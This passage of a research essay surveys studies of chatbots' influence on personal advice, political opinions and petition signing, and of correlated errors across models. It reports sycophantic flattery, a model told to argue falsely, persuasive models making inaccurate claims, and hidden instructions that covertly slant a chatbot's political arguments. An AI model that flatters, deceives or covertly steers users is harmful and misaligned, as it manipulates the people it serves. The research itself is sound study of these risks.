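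However, 59.5% of the control group said they had followed the chatbot's advice, which was mostly about hobbies. Both groups got advice, so the 16-point gap doesn't measure the effect of getting advice compared with getting none. We also don't know how many people would have done the same thing anyway, since someone who already meant to exercise more could truthfully report having followed advice to do so.

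People followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice, and even among those who called their problem very severe, 62% said they had followed it. The share of people who followed advice rose from 73.6% to 77.7% when the model had their personal details. In the long run, people who followed advice about a personal problem felt no better than those who chatted about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues warn that participants may have misremembered or wanted to give a good impression.

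Akbulut and colleagues studied personalised advice over a longer period, with 992 people discussing relationships with a model every day for five days. Some versions of the model had information about the person from a questionnaire or earlier chats, and one had none. How competent, useful and close people found the model depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. These are also ratings, which don't measure whether people followed the advice.

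The researchers at the hospital had both a survey and patient records, so they could compare what patients said with what they did. In the survey, 84.5% of patients who had received the chatbot link said they would fully comply with their doctor, compared with 90% of the others. In the records, patients with and without the link were equally likely to buy the medicines and complete the tests that their doctors ordered. Only 13% of patients answered the survey, so the survey and the records cover different groups of people. Still, the survey alone would have suggested that the link reduced compliance, which the records do not show.

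### Flattering models

A sycophantic model, one that tells users what they want to hear, might push them further in the direction they already lean. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 249 researchers for a prediction, and 82% expected AI advice to drive people with opposite leanings further apart.

Chatting with a language model brought people's decisions closer together in an experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann. The experiment used 30 decision tasks, most with real money at stake, such as splitting cash with a stranger, investing or estimating a tax bill. Each of the 1,510 participants did ten of them. They first said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or chatted for about three minutes before deciding. The chats were with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, prompted to behave like an ordinary consumer chatbot.

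The chatbot flattered users, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. Yet people with opposite leanings made choices that were 0.22 standard deviations closer together after the chat than without it. In tasks with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations.

Conlon and Schwardmann explain this by supposing that users expect flattery and discount it, but still learn from the facts in a chatbot's replies. Two findings fit this explanation. Choices converged more among people who used AI at least weekly, and so were familiar with its flattery. When the researchers made the chatbot more flattering than users were accustomed to, choices converged less, though they still did not diverge compared with no chat.

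People may respond differently to advice about personal quarrels than to tax estimates. Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford found that a flattering model made people less willing to repair a past conflict. However, the researchers compared it with a model they had told to do the opposite of flattering, so, as Conlon and Schwardmann point out, the study doesn't show the flattering model's effect compared with no AI. Cheng said such advice could erode people's ability to handle uncomfortable situations (Stanford University, 2026). The team also found that models become more critical when told to begin their replies with "wait a minute".

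*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 people who discussed personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging model, or with none. Users of the flattering model reported stronger intentions to act on its advice. They also rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral model. They did not report spending less time with other people.

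So the flattering model changed how people felt, but not the one everyday behaviour the researchers asked about. Ibrahim and colleagues did not observe whether anyone followed the advice. In a separate test, 500 people could choose among three models, and 55% preferred to continue with the flattering one. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, by contrast, found the extra-flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. Perhaps the results differ because people want sympathy when discussing a friend but information when discussing an investment.

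### Assistants that are always wrong

Users can discount flattery if they know it is there. Errors are harder to discount, because people usually ask about things they do not know. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether users notice these errors.

In their third experiment, 420 students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, then got advice from an AI assistant on five of them. On the first four, the assistant argued for the right answer with some students and for a wrong answer with others. On the fifth, it argued for a wrong answer with every student. The fifth question was always one the student had answered correctly and with great confidence, 95% on average.

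Among students who conversed with the assistant and learned the correct answer after each round, 21% gave up their own correct answer if the assistant had always been wrong before, and 67% did if it had always been right. This feedback made students less likely to be misled by a consistently bad assistant, but more likely to be misled by a good one that suddenly failed.

Without feedback, a bad record made no clear difference. The assistant that had always been wrong persuaded 48% of students and the one that had been right persuaded 38%, a gap that chance could easily explain. An earlier experiment without feedback gave similar results. When students were unsure of their answers, and so easier to persuade, both kinds of assistant persuaded them about 90% of the time. Students in that experiment rated the unreliable assistant as wrong more often but followed its advice just as readily.

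In the third experiment, the assistant persuaded 42% of students on the last question when it could argue its case, but only 17% when it just displayed an answer. An AI can sway some people even when it gives no advice. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) found that over 40% of participants gave up a guaranteed dollar after hearing that an AI had predicted their choice, far more than when a random device set the prize.

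These figures are high partly because of the design. Jones and colleagues told the model, GPT-4.5, to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie. An ordinary assistant would not be wrong every time, and the students lost nothing by giving a wrong answer. The finding about feedback is more likely to hold elsewhere. Someone who takes advice on a career or a diet may wait years for the result, and even then may not know whether the advice caused it.

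### What separates strong effects from weak ones

The studies measured different things, so their results do not line up on one scale.

| Study | What the researchers recorded | Did people already have a view? | Did the advice lean one way for everybody who got it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Prescriptions and tests in hospital records | Few mentioned drugs or tests | Yes | 4.6 points fewer prescriptions, 2.7 points more tests |
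| Choi and colleagues | Portfolios, with a small real bonus | Yes, their own portfolio | Yes, within each group | 37% of the difference in advice carried over |
| Maier and colleagues | Donations from a possible prize | Yes, a planned amount | No, the model adapted to each person | No detectable difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Choices, mostly for real money | Yes, a leaning | No, it favoured each person's leaning | Opposite sides 0.22 standard deviations closer |
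| Jones and colleagues, third experiment, conversations | Answers to questions, with nothing at stake | Yes, 95% confident | Yes, always against the student's correct answer | 21% to 67% switched |
| Luettgau and colleagues | What people said weeks later | Not known | No single direction | 75.6% said they followed it |

A model's advice seems to have a larger average effect when it consistently leans one way. The hospital's chatbot gave nearly everybody the same message about drugs and tests, so the individual effects added up. In the donation experiment, the model's advice stayed near each person's starting point, so there was no common push to shift the average. The pension experiment supports this reading, since the researchers fixed the direction of the advice and the two groups moved apart.

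Advice has less effect on people who already hold a view, but it still has some. Jones and colleagues found that the assistant persuaded students less often when they were more confident at the start. The Korean employees had just built their own portfolios, yet they still moved towards the AI's recommendation. Of all participants, 27% believed that their first portfolio beat the recommendation on both risk and return, but only 3% had a portfolio that did. Those who were mistaken about this changed their portfolios as much as the others did, but less of the change was towards the recommendation.

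It may also matter who raises the subject, though this has the least evidence of the possible explanations. A patient who comes in with a cough and leaves the chat thinking about a blood test has a new question for the doctor, while someone deciding on a donation has already thought about donating. No experiment has isolated this factor, and the hospital and donation studies also differ in country, stakes and almost everything else.

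### One reader with great power

In all these experiments, each person's decision mostly affected that person. But a judge or minister who acts on a model's answer can affect many other people, and an average over thousands of patients is weak evidence of what one official will do.

In letters published by Senator Chuck Grassley in October 2025, two US federal judges confirmed that their rulings had included text from AI tools. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research on an opinion in a securities case. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, a search product that runs on several models, to help draft an order. The order temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools and universities. Both the opinion and the order contained serious errors, and both judges said that their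 staff had released the drafts before the usual review.

Here the text had legal force as soon as the court issued it, whether or not it had persuaded the judge. Lawyers in the cases noticed the mistakes within weeks. Neals withdrew the opinion and Wingate replaced the order. Sceptics expect institutions to make this kind of correction, and it worked here because each side in a lawsuit has lawyers with a reason to read every line. The letters do not show whether either judge would have ruled differently without the tools, so the tools' effect on the outcomes is unknown.

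In January 2023, Colombian judge Juan Manuel Padilla quoted ChatGPT's answers in a ruling that an insurer should cover an autistic child's treatment. The country's Constitutional Court reviewed the case in 2024 and found that Padilla had reached his decision before consulting ChatGPT, and that its answers therefore had not determined the ruling.

There is less evidence about ministers. In 2025, after a freedom-of-information request by *New Scientist*, Britain's technology department released questions that Peter Kyle, then the minister in charge, had asked ChatGPT, including why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The department said that Kyle did not use the tool as a substitute for officials' advice. The released chats show what Kyle read, but finding an effect would require linking an answer to a decision, as the researchers in Sichuan could do with prescriptions.

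## Whether a model can change political views and actions

People with a sore knee may ask a chatbot for advice, but hardly anyone asks one to change their politics. In a 1992 book, the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. These steps correspond to exposure and uptake, so their rates multiply. If a chatbot persuades one in ten of the people who argue with it, but only one voter in a thousand ever does, it persuades one voter in 10,000.

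Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only whether people accept a message once they receive it. Researchers pay participants to discuss a political issue with a model instructed to persuade them, so every participant receives the message.

### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether talking to a language model changes people's political views. In the study, 76,977 British adults rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement on one of 707 political issues, talked to one of 19 models, and rated the statement again. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. Compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, those who talked to GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or Grok 3 moved by about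 9 to 12 points. A ten-point shift on this scale does not mean that ten people in a hundred changed sides.

A conversation with GPT-4o shifted people's views 41% more than a 200-word message written by the same model, and the difference was 52% for GPT-4.5.

Larger models were modestly more persuasive, with ten times as much training computation adding about 1.6 points. Changes developers made after a model's main training could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which of at least a dozen candidate replies would persuade a participant most, and sent only that reply. This raised a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a fairly persuasive chatbot. Tailoring the arguments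 to the individual added less than half a point on average.

Instructing the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Across the strategies, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

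Many of the extra claims were false. When researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one of the experiments. The false claims probably were not what persuaded people, because a model that the researchers told to invent information became less accurate but no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to make 25 claims in one chat runs out of true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of settings had an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had started out opposed. Nearly 30% of the claims made with those settings were inaccurate.

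### Better than campaign ads and expert persuaders

In the immigration experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as persuasive as a video of a teacher, but newer models have been more persuasive than a video. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested four models from 2025 on the same question about college fees. The chats raised support for the lower fees by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign-style video.

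The four models' effects differed less from one another than from the video's effect. Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect, 22.4 points, and Grok 4 the smallest, 18.8. A campaign that lost access to Claude could have switched to Grok and kept more than four-fifths of the effect. The gap was wider on a minimum wage question, where the weakest model's effect was about three-quarters of the strongest model's.

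Chatbots move people's preferences between well-known candidates less. According to AEI's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, a summary of research in *Nature*, about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. That was still roughly four times the average effect of political ads tested in 2016 and 2020. Chatbots had larger effects in Canada and Poland.

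A skilled human in a text chat is a harder comparison for a model than a teacher's video or an ad, because the human can reply. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared several models with four kinds of human persuader, without telling participants which they were talking to. On a 100-point scale, the models raised participants' agreement by 8.2 points more than ordinary online workers did, and by 5.6 points more than the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 such workers. They also outperformed professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers, by 5.9 points.

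The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, came closest to the AI, finishing 4.6 points behind. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers then gave 43 of them a coaching tool that let them reread their old conversations and see what the AI would have written at any point. The AI still led by 4.1 points.

The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to human length and speed. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The limits also cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, so its advantage seems to come mostly from the amount of information it can deliver. That advantage may not carry over to spoken conversation, where people can't take in 300 words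 at once. Participants also couldn't protect themselves from bad information, since those who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied.

### From opinions to petitions and donations

A changed answer on a survey may not lead to any action. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models tried to get 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to the treatment of pigs. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a petition page and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind it. The persuasive chats raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a control group that chatted with an AI about something neutral, such as recycling.

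The instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. A moderate relation is still possible in both cases because there are so few points. For example, a correlation of 0.05 from 15 points is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5.

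Other results from the same experiments are better evidence for this. In the second experiment, giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. It added 16.2 points, while a mixture of all the strategies added 23.7. Opinions also changed mainly among participants who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already had. A model can thus increase political action without changing anyone's mind, and an experiment that measures only opinions would miss this effect.

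Signing a petition takes little effort, however, and these participants were already taking a paid survey when they were asked to sign. The first experiment also included a more demanding task, in which participants could click the screen up to 100 times to raise money for the organisation. The persuasive chat added only 2.3 clicks, and this increase was no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the findings may not extend to more demanding behaviour.

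The final test in the study of expert persuaders measured donations to Save the Children from a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, people gave 21 pence more after a chat with Claude Opus 4.6, and about 7 pence more after a chat with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, talking to a model made no detectable difference. That model was an ordinary adviser with no instructions to raise money, and the possible prize was £97. The two results are compatible if the effect depends on whether somebody has told the model to seek donations.

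### What a conversation costs

A campaign that wants voters to talk to its chatbot has to find them and get them to start. Chen and colleagues, who ran the earlier immigration experiment, included this expense in an estimate of the cost per persuaded voter:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ share of those reached who change their view

As their example of ordinary campaigning, the researchers used online video ads that viewers can't skip. Campaign professionals put the cost at about $50 per thousand views, or 5 cents each. In the immigration experiment, the teacher's video had raised support for the lower college fees by about 5 percentage points a month later. Because people watching YouTube pay less attention than people in a paid study, the researchers assumed that the ads would have only 1% of that effect. That is 0.05 percentage points, or one viewer in 2,000.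 At 5 cents a view, the cost is $100 per person persuaded.

They bought ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to the chatbot, and got 55 conversations for $199.74. Including 5 cents of computing, each conversation cost $3.68. At a rate of 5 persuaded people per hundred, that is about $74 per persuaded voter. They also tried paying people to chat, recruiting them through the ads or the survey platform Prolific.

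| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed effect, in percentage points | Cost per persuaded voter | Voters it might persuade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskippable video ads | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 | 21,000 in a month |
| Chatbot, through ads | $3.68 | 5 | $74 | Not estimated separately |
| Chatbot, through ads offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 | 57,000, if half of US adults saw the ad |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 | 5,500 |

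Nearly all the chatbot's cost comes from getting people to talk to it. The computing costs very little, but of 8,253 people who saw the ad offering a dollar, only 73 sent the chatbot more than one message. The last column shows the same difficulty in reaching people. Prolific has around 110,000 active users in the United States, and a campaign that persuaded 5% of those it recruited would soon run out of people to recruit.

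The comparison also treats the two methods unequally, as the researchers acknowledge, because it counts only 1% of the survey effect for ads but 100% for the chatbot. When they asked 12 experts how much of the ads' effect would survive outside a survey, the median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. At 14%, the ads would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, it would cost about $340 to $530. The finding that chatbots are cheaper therefore depends on an untested assumption. Newer models persuade more people per conversation, which lowers the chatbot's cost, but a 50% gain would not make up for a reduction that large.

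### Eight weeks of covert argument

A company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't need to pay to reach people. It could add a hidden instruction for the model to argue for a political position whenever the subject came up. Grok did something similar in May 2025, but very crudely, and a subtler attempt might go unnoticed.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot to test whether it could change people's political views. It had web search, voice and a phone app, like commercial chatbots, and ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5. They recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used the chatbot for four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for another eight weeks and paid them for each week they had at least ten conversations,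 on any topic.

In the covert group, a hidden instruction told the model to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The model could do this at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where the point came up naturally. The other two groups used the chatbot without that instruction. At the end, each person in one of these two groups also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their mind about basic income, as in an ordinary survey experiment.

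The researchers chose basic income to help the chatbot, because few Americans hold firm views on it and it is relevant to any talk of jobs, prices or automation. Even so, after five weeks only a third of the covert group had met a mention of it. The researchers then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, in all three groups to keep the comparison fair. By the end, 60% of the covert group had met a mention, a level that would have taken another 11 weeks to reach at the earlier pace. The chatbot brought up basic income in only 3.4% of the group's conversations.

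Eight weeks of this moved opinions towards the side the chatbot argued by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to 0.069 standard deviations. The one open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

Velez and colleagues counted support for a basic income of $1,500 a month as a yes vote in a hypothetical referendum. The open conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points, and the covert campaign shifted it by one point, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7. The covert campaign's true effect could plausibly be zero, slightly in the wrong direction, or more than three points. The estimate is this uncertain partly because a vote records only yes or no, while the main measure averages three questions and picks up smaller movements.

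Unlike most survey experiments, this one compared a chatbot with the same chatbot minus one hidden instruction. The result is therefore already the counterfactual effect of a slant in one model. A rival chatbot would have no reason to have the same instruction, so the effect doesn't need to be reduced further for the sceptic's point that a rival would have said much the same.

### Why the covert effect was ten times smaller

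Low exposure explains only part of the gap. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of getting at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected only people who got such an argument, the effect on them was 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations. That is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

Timing may account for some of the rest of the tenfold difference, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect within minutes, while many covert arguments were weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose own messages had given the chatbot an opening in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect on those who got an argument was 0.14. This is consistent with an effect that fades quickly, but it is only suggestive, because these people differ from the others in what they talk about. A follow-up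 planned for a month later would have shown how long each effect lasted, but the researchers dropped it because the covert effect was so small.

The covert conversations also contained little argument. In a typical one, the sentences that named basic income came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open chat. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings got more than twice as many arguments as those whose conversations offered the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

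A company could make its chatbot argue more often or at greater length, but users might object. Even with this restrained version, the covert group was slightly more likely than the control group to call the chatbot biased and to feel it was trying to persuade them, by about 0.12 standard deviations each. They were also less inclined to recommend it or keep using it. Their use did not fall detectably during the eight weeks, though the payments gave them a reason to stay. Suspicion can also make a chatbot less persuasive. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that telling people ChatGPT was biased against their side reduced its ability to persuade them.

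### Do survey experiments overstate the danger?

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anybody into a long political argument. Hackenburg and colleagues had already called this a critical bottleneck in 2025. The field experiment supports this conclusion well for a model that has to bring up politics itself, but it is weaker evidence about three other situations.

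Sometimes the user brings up politics. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes Mia Taylor, a voter in Los Angeles County who faced dozens of local contests, photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude declined at first, but linked her to voter guides when she asked for well-regarded progressive groups and strategic options. Claude did not have to raise the subject, but Taylor had also chosen the political direction herself.

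Such requests are rare. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, about 51 in every 10,000 US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about 1 in 10,000 asked for a voting recommendation. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, which uses data from April and May, found that only 3% of political conversations ended in advice and that a state primary raised the share of conversations that were political by about 20%. Free Systems argues that a small share can still matter when total use is enormous. It notes that politics made up only about 6% of what people saw on Facebook when many worried about the site's influence on elections.

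Velez and colleagues point out that people who discuss politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and so the hardest to persuade. A reader of the Free Systems article suggested instead that people ask about things they are unsure of, and so may be easier to sway. Both could be right, since someone with firm views on the presidency may know nothing about the candidates for county council.

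In a pilot before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For half of them, a hidden instruction made it argue that social media is good for mental health, and for the rest it gave a balanced account. The slanted version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the later effect on basic income, although it was just as covert. The difference was 0.10 after three weeks and no longer detectable after nine. The instruction allowed a much fuller argument than a passing sentence or two. These results suggest that a hidden slant can have a moderate effect for a while when people are already discussing the subject, and that concealment is not the main obstacle to changing their opinions.

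People may also use a chatbot for years, but the field experiment lasted only eight weeks. Its weekly surveys showed no sign of a growing effect. Whether an effect would grow over a longer period depends on how much of each conversation's effect lasts. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the comparison with expert persuaders, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

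If each effect shrank to 40% of its size every month, the total effect of one persuasive conversation a month would level off at about 1.7 times the effect of a single conversation (1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + ... = 1.67). If about 15% of each effect never faded, the total would keep growing, unless people grew tired of hearing the same case. No experiment described here followed people through repeated conversations for long enough to distinguish these possibilities. Influence over many years would also require successive models to have the same slant.

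The third situation is a close vote. Suppose a third of voters use one chatbot, and a hidden instruction raises the yes vote among them by one percentage point. The yes vote in the whole electorate rises by a third of a point, enough to turn a defeat by 49.8% to 50.2% into a narrow win. The true effect among users may be zero, and Velez and colleagues expect less movement on a polarised issue or in a prominent election than on basic income. But they tested only a restrained instruction, and a company that trained its model to persuade might change more votes.

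Outsiders would have some chance of catching a covert campaign by sending the same questions to a chatbot every week and checking whether its answers had become more political, since the campaign has to appear in what users read. A slant on one local contest would be harder to find than a general lean to the left or right, because few auditors would think to ask about it. None of these experiments covered a local contest, although voters have the weakest opinions about local contests and the most reason to ask a chatbot about them, and a few hundred votes can decide the result.

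## How small tendencies add up across many users

If a chatbot changed the mind of one user in a hundred, hardly anyone would notice. The argument from scale is that this could still matter a lot, because one chatbot talks to so many people. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that "a small misalignment multiplied by hundreds of millions of people" can do a great deal of harm. A misalignment is a gap between what a model does and what people want from it. Altman applied the same argument to benefits, writing that a small new capability could do an enormous amount of good.

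Askell and Carlsmith similarly argue that because Claude talks with so many people at once, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. They also warn that a model may repeat an error across many conversations, which can make the error harder to correct.

A nudge moves people in one direction, so its total effect grows with the number of users. A repeated error may not push people in any particular direction, but it can cause serious harm by concentrating an ordinary number of mistakes in a single day.

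### How many people use one model

OpenAI said in early December 2026 that more than 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week and over 100 million of them paid for it, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's. The weekly figure had been 900 million in February. People also increasingly use ChatGPT to look things up. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), which summarises an interview with the product's consumer lead, puts ChatGPT's volume of search-like questions at about 20% of Google's.

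The true number of people is probably lower than 1.2 billion. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) cites OpenAI's admission that it may count someone with several accounts or devices more than once. ChatGPT also runs several models, so one set of weights may not serve all these users.

A model's lean on one subject can affect only the users who raise it. If one in 200 of its 1.2 billion users asks about pensions in a given week, that is 6 million people. If the lean changes what 1% of them do, it changes 60,000 decisions, which is a large number but far smaller than the total number of users.

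### A steady lean and a shared mistake

If a model's tendency changes one decision in a thousand, it changes 1,000 decisions in a million. A million human advisers would have tendencies too, but some would be too cautious and others too bold, so much of the effect would cancel out. Copies of one model share the same tendencies, so their effects cancel out much less.

Suppose a model makes *N* decisions, each with a chance *p* of being wrong. The expected number of errors is *Np*, whether or not the errors are related. How far the actual number tends to be from *Np* depends on the correlation between errors, ρ (rho). This is 0 if an error in one decision doesn't change the chance of an error in another, and 1 if all the decisions are right or wrong together.

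To find the spread, score each decision 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The variance of one score, which is the square of its standard deviation, is p(1 − p). The variance of the total is the sum of the *N* individual variances, plus a term for every ordered pair of decisions. There are N(N − 1) such pairs, and each adds ρp(1 − p). Together:

variance of the number of errors = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

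For a million decisions with a 1% error rate, the expected number of errors is always 10,000, but the standard deviation changes enormously:

| Correlation between errors, ρ | Standard deviation of the number of errors |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 100 |
| 0.0001 | about 1,000 |
| 0.01 | about 9,950 |
| 1 | about 99,500 |

If a model makes a million decisions with a 1% chance of error in each, it will make 10,000 errors on average. With independent errors, the total would nearly always fall between 9,700 and 10,300. But if the errors on any two decisions had a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation of the total would be almost 10,000. Someone who compared a few hundred pairs of decisions would be unlikely to detect a correlation that small.

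Very different patterns of errors can have the same variance. A correlation of about 0.01 could mean almost no errors on half of all days and about 20,000 on the other half, or 9,000 errors on 99 days out of a hundred and 109,000 on the remaining day. An office that corrects errors could plan for the first pattern, but the second would probably overwhelm it.

When errors are correlated, the standard deviation of the share of decisions that go wrong never falls below √(ρp(1 − p)), however many people use the model. In this example, that minimum is about one percentage point. If the errors were independent, the standard deviation would approach zero as the number of decisions grew.

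Using one value of ρ for every pair of users is a simplification. Two people who ask about the same tax rule are much more likely to get the same mistake than two people who ask about a tax rule and a sore knee. So we need to know how alike a model's answers are when different people ask it about similar cases.

### How alike one model's answers are

Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, asked Claude Sonnet 4 to answer 55 questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll, on subjects such as abortion, religion and military rule. Pourdavood asked each question five times, at a setting that allows a lot of randomness. Claude gave the same answer every time on 40 of the 47 questions that had more than one usable answer.

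Pourdavood also rewrote the questions as requests for advice. In one, a parent from a traditional family asks how to respond to a 19-year-old son who has just come out as gay. Each request began by saying that the user was writing from one of 12 countries, including Sweden, Japan, Bangladesh and Nigeria. Naming the country changed Claude's tone a little but had no detectable effect on the position it took.

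Claude's survey answers were most like those of people in Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand, and least like those of people in Libya and Pakistan. On most questions, Claude's answers lay outside the range of all the countries surveyed. A shared lean like this could therefore push users in nearly every country in the same direction, although some start much further from Claude's answers than others.

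Pourdavood chose questions on which countries disagree most, so the results may not apply to everyday subjects. Claude also scored its own advice, though a human coder agreed closely with the scores in a sample of 40. The five repetitions used identical wording, whereas real users describe the same problem in different ways.

*Claude's values across models and languages* (Anthropic, 2026) sampled 309,815 real conversations about subjective questions, in 20 languages and with three versions of Claude. Claude labelled the values that each reply expressed, and the analysis adjusted for the task, the topic and the user's values. Replies leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and most towards rigour in English and Russian. The language someone uses to ask for feedback on a business plan could therefore affect how good the plan seems to them.

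These results are compatible with Pourdavood's. Claude may keep the same position but express it differently, and a sentence in English that names Egypt is a weaker cue than a whole conversation in Arabic. Responses also vary more when a question has many acceptable answers. In the Korean pension experiment, GPT-4o's most common portfolio came up only 16 times in 100.

The three versions of Claude also differed from one another. Opus 4.7 leaned towards caution by 0.24 standard deviations relative to the average conversation, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, leaned slightly towards deference to the user. Such a difference is too small to see in one conversation, because conversations vary far more than that, but it affects everyone who moves from the old version to the new one.

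### How alike rival models are

An office can put each question to several rival models and take the majority answer, but this helps less when the models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tests this approach with 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

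Weaker models among the 15 may explain part of the shortfall. But if 15 models were each right only 75% of the time and erred independently, a majority vote would be right on about 98% of questions. Shared errors are the most likely reason the actual vote did so much worse.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers far more models, 349 on one set of tests and 71 on another. Pairs of models often gave the same answer even when both were wrong. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also had more similar errors, so although they make fewer mistakes, those that remain may be harder to catch by comparing one model's answers with another's.

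*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a much smaller sample. All four models tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, were wrong on six of 46 difficult science questions, and GPT-4.1 and the Claude models were often highly confident in the wrong answers they shared. With so few questions, some of this agreement could be chance.

Multiple-choice tests probably exaggerate how similar models are. Two models that guess among three wrong options will agree a third of the time, while in a chat many more wrong answers are possible. Still, the six models that researchers compared with the Sichuan hospital's chatbot gave open-ended answers, and all of them recommended medical tests in much the same way.

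Researchers use the term *algorithmic monoculture* when many institutions rely on one system, or on systems that fail in the same ways. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop if every plant is the same variety.

Suppose 1,000 qualified people apply to the same five employers, and each employer's screening program wrongly rejects 20% of them. That makes 1,000 wrong rejections in total, whichever programs the employers use. If the programs err independently, the chance that all five reject a given person is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000, so probably nobody is rejected by all five. If the employers all use the same model with the same instructions, the same 200 people may be rejected by all five. No single employer would see anything unusual, because its own error rate is 20% in both cases.

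Buying from different suppliers would help less than the employers might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also finds that 20 models made correlated errors when assessing résumés.

### How much one company can change its users

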